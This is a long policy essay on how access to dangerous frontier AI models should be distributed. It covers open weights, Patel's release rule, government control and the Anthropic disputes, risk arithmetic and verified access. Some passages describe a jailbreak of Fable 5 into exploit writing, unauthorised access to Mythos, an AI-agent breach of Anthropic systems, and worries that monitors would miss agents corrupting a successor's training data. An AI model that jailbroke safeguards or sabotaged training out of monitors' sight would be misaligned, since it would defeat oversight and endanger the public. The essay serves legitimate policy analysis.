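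Open-weight models make it harder for a few incumbents to control the market, because other firms can build on them without paying for their own training runs. They also allow independent study. Some research into how models work can't be done through a hosted service because it requires the weights. Outsiders with a copy can also check a developer's claims and test the model by attacking it with the same tools a criminal would have. Finally, open weights allow local control. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records abroad, and defenders can run it on their own code even if no developer has chosen them as a partner.

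The best objection is that criminals get all this too. Tse and colleagues accept it more readily than many advocates of openness do. Like Toh and Jain, they warn that the developer can't monitor a downloaded copy or stop anyone from removing its safeguards. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they train the model further on ordinary data. If someone finds a dangerous fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

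Their main reply is that running and adapting the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so well-resourced actors will account for most misuse at the frontier. This eases concern about lone amateurs but does much less to ease concern about states and organised criminals, and a group that could afford to run a model stripped of its safeguards could also sell access to people who couldn't. Even so, Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to stop at a lower level of danger than developers of closed ones, because a closed model's host can still step in after release.

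Open weights are also an incomplete answer to the coup argument. They prevent a company from being the only holder of the model it publishes, but its strongest model may remain private. Publishing the weights also doesn't give others the data centres to run them, and a company that can run a billion copies has a large advantage over a university that can run a hundred copies of the same model. The case for openness is strongest for models whose dangerous capabilities add little to what people can already do, because the benefits are real and criminals have less to gain.

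### Public release before internal use

Most proposals about access concern how soon outsiders should get a model, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also wants to restrict insiders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a new model to help build a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposed an amendment on 2 December that would require the public to have had the model for at least 90 days first. Brinton had made a similar proposal, without the fixed period, a week earlier in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*.

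Under Patel's rule, to use his own example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if it also sold Fable, the version with safeguards. The rule wouldn't require a company to release everything it trains, or to release anything without safeguards.

He argues that building a successor is the most dangerous thing anyone can do with a model, because the successor can do everything the present model can and more. A company that doesn't trust its safeguards when the public uses the model should trust them even less when the model is building its successor. If the company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, he doubts they would catch a group of AI agents corrupting the training data for the next model.

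Patel also expects the gap between internal and public models to widen unless someone intervenes. As progress speeds up, a delay of a few months means a larger difference in ability. Releasing a model also requires work that doesn't help the company's own research, such as building filters and dealing with lawyers, and releases that threaten people's jobs may provoke the government. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, roughly a third of all use of Claude is now Anthropic's own, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. If so, paying customers already matter less to Anthropic than its public image suggests, and Patel thinks the company may eventually not need them.

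Patel oversimplifies the comparison between the public and the laboratory. A model that obeys any instruction is dangerous in public because some of the public are malicious, but it might be fairly safe with a few honest researchers. Patel's argument works better for models with aims of their own, which are dangerous whoever uses them. It also works if the insiders aren't honest, because a chief executive planning a coup would want a perfectly obedient model.

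AdamYedidia, who found the rest of the essay largely persuasive, doubted that a few months of public use without incident would show that a model was safe for building its successor. Patel's own proposal gives good reason for that doubt. He suggests that public versions might refuse to do frontier AI research. If they did refuse, 90 days of public use would reveal nothing about how the model behaves when it does that research.

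He suggests the refusal because a foreign developer not bound by the rule could otherwise use the released model to improve its own systems while American companies waited. Refusals would reduce this advantage, and Brinton thinks such a rule would still let the United States keep its lead over China. But rivals could look for ways around the refusals, or train their own models on the answers they were allowed to get. Both proposals would therefore depend on safeguards holding against well-funded opponents while the company that built the model waited.

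The rule could also tempt companies to release too early. Every week spent improving the safeguards would delay the start of the 90 days, so a company in a hurry would want to declare the safeguards finished. Patel says developers should take the time they need, but the rule would penalise them for doing so.

Legislators, researchers and competitors would still learn from a public release roughly what a company could do before it used that ability to go further. But outsiders would get the filtered version while the company kept the full one, so the rule would reduce secrecy more than it would share power. Patel wants the rule to bind the whole industry, which would also require an outside enforcer who knew when each model finished training and what its developer was using it for.

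## The case for putting public authorities in charge

A government is the natural candidate for such an enforcer. Supporters of public control think that bodies voters can remove should decide who gets a weapons-grade capability, as they do with actual weapons, rather than company executives or anyone who can download a model. Some officials already compare the best models to weapons. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that CIA director John Ratcliffe had compared their capabilities to nuclear weapons. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has publicly asked whether elected governments or private companies should have more power over AI.

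A government can have power over a model without holding it, by leaving it on the developer's computers and reserving the right to inspect it, license it or block its release. This would keep the advantages of having few holders. A law that bound every developer would also stop the most optimistic one from deciding for the rest, at least within one country.

### What the Mythos decision showed

Just Security considers Anthropic's choices in April reasonable, but makes this argument because the next company with the same capabilities might release its model at once. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify by how much or how to measure the reduction, so companies still decide what level of risk is acceptable. Just Security also finds it ironic that the US government, having declined to regulate the leading developers, came to depend on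 one it was openly at odds with.

The proposed remedy starts with computer chips. Training a frontier model takes vast numbers of specialised chips, which a handful of firms produce and a few cloud providers rent out, so a government can control them more easily than software. It could license training runs above a set amount of computing power and require a risk assessment before a developer gets access to that power. A regulator could then test the finished model and pause its release if it exceeded a threshold set in advance. Just Security proposes using California's threshold for large-scale harm. California currently uses it only to require companies to report what they are doing about the risk.

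Critics of SB 1047, a more ambitious California bill that the governor vetoed, said that the amount of computing power was a poor measure of danger and that making developers build in a "kill switch" would discourage open models. Just Security's plan tries to avoid both objections by using expected harm as the threshold and acting before release, which is the only time a regulator can act on an open-weight model. But somebody would have to predict the harm, which is hard even after testing, as the UK institute's trials of Mythos Preview showed. Just Security also accepts that control of chips is temporary, because technology eventually spreads past any chokepoint.

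Just Security compares the power to pause a release to a stress test for banks, and assures developers that the regulator would step in only when they wanted to release a model widely, not while they trained, tested and refined it. That leaves a large gap, because a model can be used internally before it is released. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, and someone using AI to seize power would have no reason to release it at all.

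Amos Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also address "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Chan and Manning complained to Gioino about missing safeguards on internal use. They have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so their complaint is harder to dismiss as an outsider's guess.

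A regulator would need different powers to oversee internal use than to oversee releases. Companies announce releases, so an official can ask to see the model first. Internal use is continuous and hidden from outsiders, so a regulator would need inspectors on site or reliable records of what staff and their AI agents were doing. Those inspectors would also learn trade secrets and see the strongest models before anyone else outside the company, which makes it more important that somebody can check the regulator.

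### The bills before Congress

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Congress has not passed any of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws.

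The proposals' rules for releasing models differ most in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so a slow regulator would delay the release. If the regulator could only block releases, a slow one would let the model through. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers might welcome that, but if the regulator blocked one of their models, they and a court would have little to judge the decision against.

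The SAFE AI draft would go furthest in regulating how companies use their own models internally. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which bears on Patel's concern about models that build their successors. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, relied more on paperwork. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and continuing assessments, with duties that depended on the developer's size. An auditor could examine internal use under such rules, but would probably learn of a problem later than an evaluator on the premises. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement wouldn't by itself restrain a company that kept its best model for its own use.

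The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made developers report serious safety incidents promptly. The SAFE AI draft would go further by making them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. However, most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within a year.

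On 29 September, a Republican objection blocked a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to create an AI Safety Board. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The same day, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

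The negotiators' draft would have given AI companies a duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which drew on a Reuters report. It would also have overridden state AI laws, strengthening the federal government but weakening the states, some of which had acted while Congress had not. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, proposing to ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (PBS News, 2026) reported.

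### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government that can block a dangerous model can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes or to make the company serve its leaders. Heads of state are among the people Forethought considers most likely to plot a coup. Even without a new law, the US government had two serious confrontations with Anthropic in 2026, and both give some support to this objection.

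The first dispute began over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic sought assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Department of Defense then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that can shut a supplier out of government work. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the move "legally dubious".

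The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The argument has some merit, because a developer that can monitor, alter or withdraw a hosted model can still do so when an army is using it, and no general would want a supplier to switch off a system during an operation. But Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else. Treating the refusal as a security threat gives every other developer a reason to accept whatever the government asks.

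The courts disagreed about the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explained that the government had made parallel designations under two laws. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

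Anthropic persuaded one court that the government had violated the Constitution, yet it remained a designated risk. The dissent and the California ruling show that judges were willing to scrutinise the government's national security claims, but a government with several overlapping powers can lose under one law and still get much of what it wanted under another.

### The June export-control order

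The second confrontation was over the models themselves. In early June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers could offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

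The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses then had to work out where they were using the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to check for requests from internal tools and automated agents, as well as from employees who logged in directly. The law firm described the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

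Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bove reported that the administration publicly explained the order by saying hostile actors might jailbreak the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government issued the order after their report reached it.

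Anthropic repeated the tests with other models. Weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the technique added almost no risk. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the company says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

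The government may have had further evidence or a broader worry. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought public evidence of the models' offensive capabilities gave the department factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence services. That concern is a better reason for restricting Mythos 5, the less guarded version, than for withdrawing Fable 5 from the public.

Lawyers also had to guess at the legal basis. Three days after the order, Brian Egan noted in Just Security that the government had not published the order, its reasons or the authority for it. The most likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the Act's regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed"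 letter, without first consulting the public.

According to Lawfare, this framework was at least plausible on its face. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it fitted badly, because a customer of a hosted model receives its answers, not the model, and the letter named the models without identifying any controlled answers. The department might have meant to control potential access to answers not yet produced, but its own export-control bureau had said that potential access doesn't count as a release. Another difficulty, according to Mayer Brown, is that the provisions on military intelligence concern particular countries, such as China and Russia, and the department had never before used such grounds to require a licence for every foreigner.

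The government, rather than a court, ended the restrictions. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

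In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. His department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic separately promised government testers earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

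Those commitments may well make the models safer, but the government obtained them under an order whose legal basis it had not published. Anthropic was not well placed to refuse because it had recently filed to sell shares to the public. Bove noted that open hostility from the administration, or the risk that it might switch the models off again, could obstruct the sale.

It is less clear that the order was a punishment. Anthropic had resisted several of the administration's demands, and Politico reported that these included requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But OpenAI, which had not had the same public fight with the Pentagon, also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Altman said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". Officials seem to have been worried about the models in general and to have improvised.

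Even if officials acted in good faith, the order had several of the same faults as Anthropic's choice of partners in April. Officials published no criteria, and the order cut off people who had no say in it, most of whom could not vote against the government responsible. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. The argument that public authorities are better because voters can remove them holds for Americans, but a dangerous model affects everyone, and this order was aimed specifically at foreigners.

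### Who can check the government

Supporters of public control can reply that people can challenge a state's decisions in ways that they cannot yet challenge a company's. An organisation that Anthropic left out of Glasswing could not appeal. When the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. In the Pentagon dispute, a judge could examine the government's motives as well as its paperwork.

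Legislators could also question officials. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that a House committee had questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, about Lutnick's letter. He said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the rules didn't require them to. If Congress dislikes his answers, it can rewrite the export-control rules and cut the department's budget. Congress could also question Anthropic's chief executive about how he chose the Glasswing partners, but it would need a new kind of law to overrule a company's choice of customers.

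These checks were slow compared with the order, which disabled both models within hours and ended in less than three weeks. They also depend on what the law says. No rule required an interagency review, so Kessler could admit that there had been none, and the appeals court's majority accepted the government's account of the security risk. A company that expects to need officials' goodwill may also prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June.

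This is a good reason to write the power into a statute. Anthropic, while objecting to the order, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". The statute could require the regulator to publish its test for danger and give written reasons for its decisions, which a court could review quickly. It could also make an emergency order expire unless a judge renewed it. Without those limits, a new licensing law would mostly give officials a firmer legal basis for doing what they did in June.

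The hardest part would be judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have started to draft a scale for this. It would measure how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparisons are right. A regulator could use a scale like this to explain why one jailbreak justified withdrawing a model and another didn't, though it would be unwise to let the companies under review set the threshold.

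Courts also can't act until someone brings a case. A company whose model the government blocks has a reason to sue, and so do its customers. But if an agency and a developer agree on a secret use of a model, neither is likely to sue, and the people it harms may never find out.

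## Comparing the two risks

Critics of the companies and critics of open access worry about different holders of dangerous AI capabilities, and both can describe a plausible catastrophe. To compare the risks, it helps to know how many holders there are, how likely each is to cause a catastrophe in a given year, and how bad it would be. Nobody has good figures for the last two, but simple arithmetic can show what the comparison depends on.

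If N holders act independently and each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − p)^N

because (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them get through the year without causing one. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used this formula to ask how long a civilisation would survive once many people could end it. To estimate how many people might be able to exploit a dangerous genetic technique, Sotos counted the authors of five or more papers on genetic techniques over eight years and found about 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if that many people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, civilisation would have an even chance of ending within 3.8 years.

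Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 outsiders hold a dangerous AI capability and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. If only five companies hold it and each has a 1% chance, ten times an outsider's, the chance of at least one is about 4.9%. Restricting the capability to the companies is then worse only if a catastrophe caused by a company would be more than about 13 times as severe as one caused by an outsider.

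That break-even figure doesn't account for several catastrophes happening in one year. For harms that can happen repeatedly, such as cyberattacks, the break-even figure is 20, because the outsiders would cause one catastrophe a year on average and the companies one every 20 years.

The example also treats the two groups as alternatives, which they rarely are. Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders the model, but its developer keeps it too. Wide access therefore adds the outsiders' risk to the companies' risk unless it also makes the companies less dangerous. Critics of concentration think it would, because a company planning to seize power would lose its exclusive access. If wide access halved each company's risk, it would be worthwhile only if a company's catastrophe were at least about 26 times as severe as an outsider's.

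### Changing the assumptions

Some holders are more dangerous than others. If 999 of the 1,000 outsiders were harmless and the last was certain to cause a catastrophe, the average risk would still be 0.1%, but the chance of a catastrophe would be 100%, up from 63% when each outsider poses a 0.1% risk. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* gives a less extreme case, in which 2,755 holders with an annual risk of one in a million each would give civilisation a median lifespan of 251 years. If just one of them had a 15% annual risk, it would fall to 4.2 years. This mostly favours having few holders, because a large group is more likely to include a very dangerous one. But if the outsiders were careful and one company was reckless, that company would account for nearly all the risk, so having few holders is reassuring only if none of them is reckless.

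Holders are not independent either, because outsiders share tools and one person who publishes a reliable jailbreak helps all the others. Suppose the outsiders can do nothing in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a jailbreak raises each one's risk to 1%. Their average risk is still 0.1%, yet the chance of a catastrophe in any given year falls from 63% to about 10%, and the break-even falls from 13 to about 2. These lower figures make wide access look much safer than it is, because about ten catastrophes would happen in the bad year. Ten in one year might also do more damage than ten spread over a decade, since the same engineers and hospitals would have to deal with them all at once.

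Companies' failures could also be linked, because they copy one another's methods and face the same pressure to release. If all five always failed together, the yearly chance of a failure would fall from 4.9% to 1%, but there would be no careful rival to expose the others or help with the recovery.

Leaks weaken the case for concentration by increasing the number of holders. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of somebody stealing a copy from one of the five companies and passing it to the same 1,000 outsiders. In the first year this would add as much as 6.3 percentage points of risk, which is more than the companies' own 4.9%. A theft would be more likely than not within seven years. By the seventh year the break-even would have fallen from 13 to about 6, because restricting access would probably no longer keep the capability from outsiders.

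A leak would be hard to reverse. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, verifying that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted would be prohibitively difficult. Governments would instead have to control the hardware that could run the model, which is much harder than controlling the hardware needed to train it.

A rival's open model can have the same effect as a leak. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months in 2025. Commey (2026) warns in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the longer tests behind this finding used only a handful of simulated networks, and that the gap between release dates does not measure how long a real attacker would need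 to obtain an equivalent model.

Wide access also helps defenders, which the formula leaves out. Commey models this by asking how quickly each group would find a substitute if the developer withheld its model. In the paper's main example, well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders about 1.43. A year after the developer decides to withhold the model, a well-resourced attacker therefore has a 61% chance of having an equivalent, compared with 50% for an ordinary defender. Releasing the model would have helped ordinary defenders more than well-resourced attackers, but opportunistic attackers, who have no other way to get such a model, would have gained the most.

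So the effect of defence depends on which attackers matter most. If they are mainly states and organised criminals, restriction may hold back defenders more than attackers. If they are mainly amateurs, restriction works well. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with removable safeguards | 43.6% |
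| Selected defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Permanently controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Controlled access did best in 38% of the combinations with the most opportunistic misuse but in only 2.5% of those with the least. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Widening the ranges raises controlled access's share to 32%, almost equal to the leading policy's. The comparison is also of little use for judging the risk of coups, because it represents political capture of a developer only as part of a one-off cost, which the main example sets at zero.

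Defenders benefit only if they turn access into working protection. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that, despite Project Glasswing, "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Access probably helps defenders even less against biological weapons, because a model that helps design a vaccine cannot manufacture and distribute it.

The last assumption concerns how long the harm lasts. People can restore the systems and prosecute the attackers after a cyberattack on banks and hospitals, but after a seizure of power, the people who would normally repair the damage may be in prison or out of office. If the attack disrupted life for a year and a dictatorship did the same amount of harm every year for 20 years, the dictatorship would be 20 times as severe, which is above the break-even of 13.

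However, the 1% risk assigned to each company covers every catastrophe it might cause, including accidents that are no worse than an outsider's attack. If only one company catastrophe in ten were a seizure of power, the seizure would have to be about 120 times as severe as an outsider's catastrophe for company catastrophes to average 13 times as severe. A permanent dictatorship could plausibly be that bad. Its likelihood is harder to establish, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably requires anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

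Irreversibility doesn't always count against the companies. Deaths in a pandemic are permanent whoever released the pathogen, and nobody can recall published weights. The argument from irreversibility is therefore a much stronger case for wider access to hacking capabilities, where outsiders mostly do repairable damage, than for wider access to help with biological weapons.

### Verified access

Some arrangements are meant to give more people access without giving it to everyone. The most developed is verified access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers but offers a less restricted version to users who prove who they are. Under this arrangement, N in the formula is larger but p is lower.

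By April 2026 OpenAI was extending its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises objective criteria and increasingly automated identity checks, arguing that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This directly answers the complaint that Anthropic handpicked its partners. OpenAI still writes the criteria, though, and it gave its most permissive model first to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

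Suppose vetting cut each user's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.01% in the earlier example of 1,000 users. The overall yearly chance of a catastrophe would fall from 63% to under 10%. But if the developer admitted one impostor with a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance would rise to 23%. Vetting therefore has to be good at excluding the worst applicants, who have the strongest reason to forge credentials or steal somebody else's.

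Monitoring can catch some impostors, but users lose privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) described Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in exchange for models without the usual filters. OpenAI warns that it may limit access where it cannot see what users are doing, for example when a customer's contract prevents it from keeping the customer's data. Anthropic argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly, so its products that return only a patch avoid part of this problem.

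People outside the programme get much less access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work, including some that is harmless. Refusals can also hinder the response to an attack. When intruders broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, commercial models refused to analyse the attack, so the company's staff had to use an open-weight model. Commey suggests giving critical organisations a vetted model on their own machines or a tested emergency override.

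Verified access also requires someone to decide who is on the list. Axios pointed out that verified access lets companies make money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly, so they gain from restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer. Giving the government control of the list removes that conflict of interest but creates others. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that the administration had to approve the customers for GPT-5.6 when OpenAI restricted it in June. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported uncertainty about the government's "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies the most advanced models before their public release.

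Toh and Jain want independent bodies to control access to AI systems and assign each system to one of three tiers. Systems for learning could have open weights and anonymous users, systems for research would require registration as they became more capable, and frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations through a service that records their use. The bodies would judge each system on its capability, autonomy, field of use and demonstrated safety, and the most worrying result would determine its tier. Calling a dangerous system educational would therefore not get it into the open tier. Toh and Jain concede that this concentrates capability in fewer hands and that weights will still leak, so they expect proliferation to become rarer and more expensive but not to end.

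### Staged release of weights

A developer can also release weights gradually, either by delaying publication or by giving them to a few people first. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 immediately and published the weights eleven days later. Waiting lets the developer watch how people use the hosted version and gives defenders time to prepare. Once the weights are published, users get the privacy and independence of running their own copy, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

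A delay helps only if defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute. Commey gives an example in which defenders need two years on average to deploy protection and attackers need three months to obtain an equivalent model. A one-year delay would then give defenders a real head start only 11% of the time. If defenders needed about five months and attackers about a year, the figure would be 70%. A developer could therefore tie publication to the number of systems that defenders have protected, though an uncooperative rival could still end the head start by publishing first.

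Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose letting only credentialed researchers download the riskier models, much as UK Biobank screens scientists who want its medical data. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use the model without copying its weights. This would preserve much independent research. But each researcher with a copy is another possible source of a leak, and a licence does little to stop misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were put to Chinese military use despite licence terms forbidding it. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

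Controls built into chips might in principle restrict what people do with a model after they have downloaded it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests checking compliance through the concentrated chip industry, with supervision by several countries and independent audits. It warns that governments could use the same controls against legitimate researchers, commercial competitors or political opponents. Such controls would reduce the danger from leaked weights but give whoever ran them a great deal of power.

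### Several holders who check one another

By the formula alone, merging five companies into one would cut the yearly risk from 4.9% to 1%, provided the merged company was no more dangerous than each of the five had been. The case for keeping several companies depends on whether they make one another safer.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) says rivals would do this by exposing one another's malpractice. By the same formula, if each of four rivals had an independent 30% chance of discovering a company's plot in time, at least one would discover it 76% of the time. That chance would be much lower if they all relied on the same detection methods or were afraid to offend the same government. The rivals would also need some view of one another's internal models, which competitors normally keep secret.

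Competition may also lead companies to neglect safety to stay ahead, although Forethought thinks that regulation could limit this and that customers may reward safer products. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would attract more determined attackers, so Forethought doesn't know whether the project's model weights would be stolen sooner than those of rival companies.

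A single project could have internal checks too, such as limits on its legal powers or a requirement to let other firms sell access to its models. Forethought trusts these less than competition because a powerful project could more easily abandon them. Forethought's best guess is that centralising development would do more harm than good, though it is very uncertain. Much of that uncertainty is about facts that can't be derived from the formula.

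### The facts in dispute

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how quickly attackers find substitutes and how long defenders take to turn access into protection. These quantities mostly concern people outside the companies, so a full comparison also needs evidence about the developers. People disagree about who should hold dangerous capabilities largely because they expect different answers to the following questions.

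What outsiders obtain and do:

- How soon can capable attackers get an equivalent model by theft, jailbreaking or download? If it takes only a few months, restriction achieves little against them.
- How many people would cause serious harm only if access were easy, and how much harm would they do? A large number is the best reason for keeping weights private.
- How often does wider access lead to protection that defenders have actually deployed, and how often do safeguards get in their way?

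How developers behave:

- Do they keep their own rules when a rival is catching up, and can they protect the weights?
- How do they use their strongest models internally, and could a few executives use one without colleagues noticing?
- Would competitors or outside researchers with similar models make misconduct less likely, or would they mainly add to the number of risky holders?

Whether anything constrains developers:

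- Can shareholders, courts, regulators, employees or journalists find out about dangerous conduct early enough to stop it?
- When they do find out, can they impose a penalty large enough to change what the company does next?

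## What unauthorised users have obtained and done

A developer that restricts a dangerous model is counting on the people it excludes not getting the same capability another way. In April 2026 a group of outsiders began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, though as far as anyone knows they did no harm with it. The attacks that alarmed governments that autumn came largely from people using cheap, easily obtained tools.

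### Two weeks with Mythos

The outsiders belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord that collects information about unreleased AI models. An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped them, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, which drew on a Bloomberg report of 21 April. The group then guessed where to find the model online. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the guess relied on details of Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models.

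When Bloomberg published its report, the group had been using Mythos regularly for two weeks and still had access. Members proved this with screenshots and a live demonstration. They said they were curious, and Bloomberg reported that they had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected its core systems.

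The group could use the model but never had its weights, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access once it knew about them. It may not have known for some time. The company said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access", which suggests that it learned of the group from journalists. Intruders are hard to detect when they come in through a contractor's authorised access.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people probably had access through the companies Anthropic had chosen. If 3,000 employees had access and each independently had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%. Anthropic had vetted about 50 organisations, which is much easier than vetting everyone who works for them.

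Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord group could get the model, China must already have it. That is plausible, but it's a guess, because the group had help from an insider and nobody has published evidence of a Chinese intrusion.

### Breaches at the developers

In October, the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's defunct cost-cutting office, founded the company. Its agents got in through flaws in other companies' administrative and sales software and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), citing a Washington Post story.

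Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it hadn't exposed model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company blocked the access the same day. In *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) writes that Anthropic complained that Cathedral had broken the rules of the company's bug-bounty scheme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

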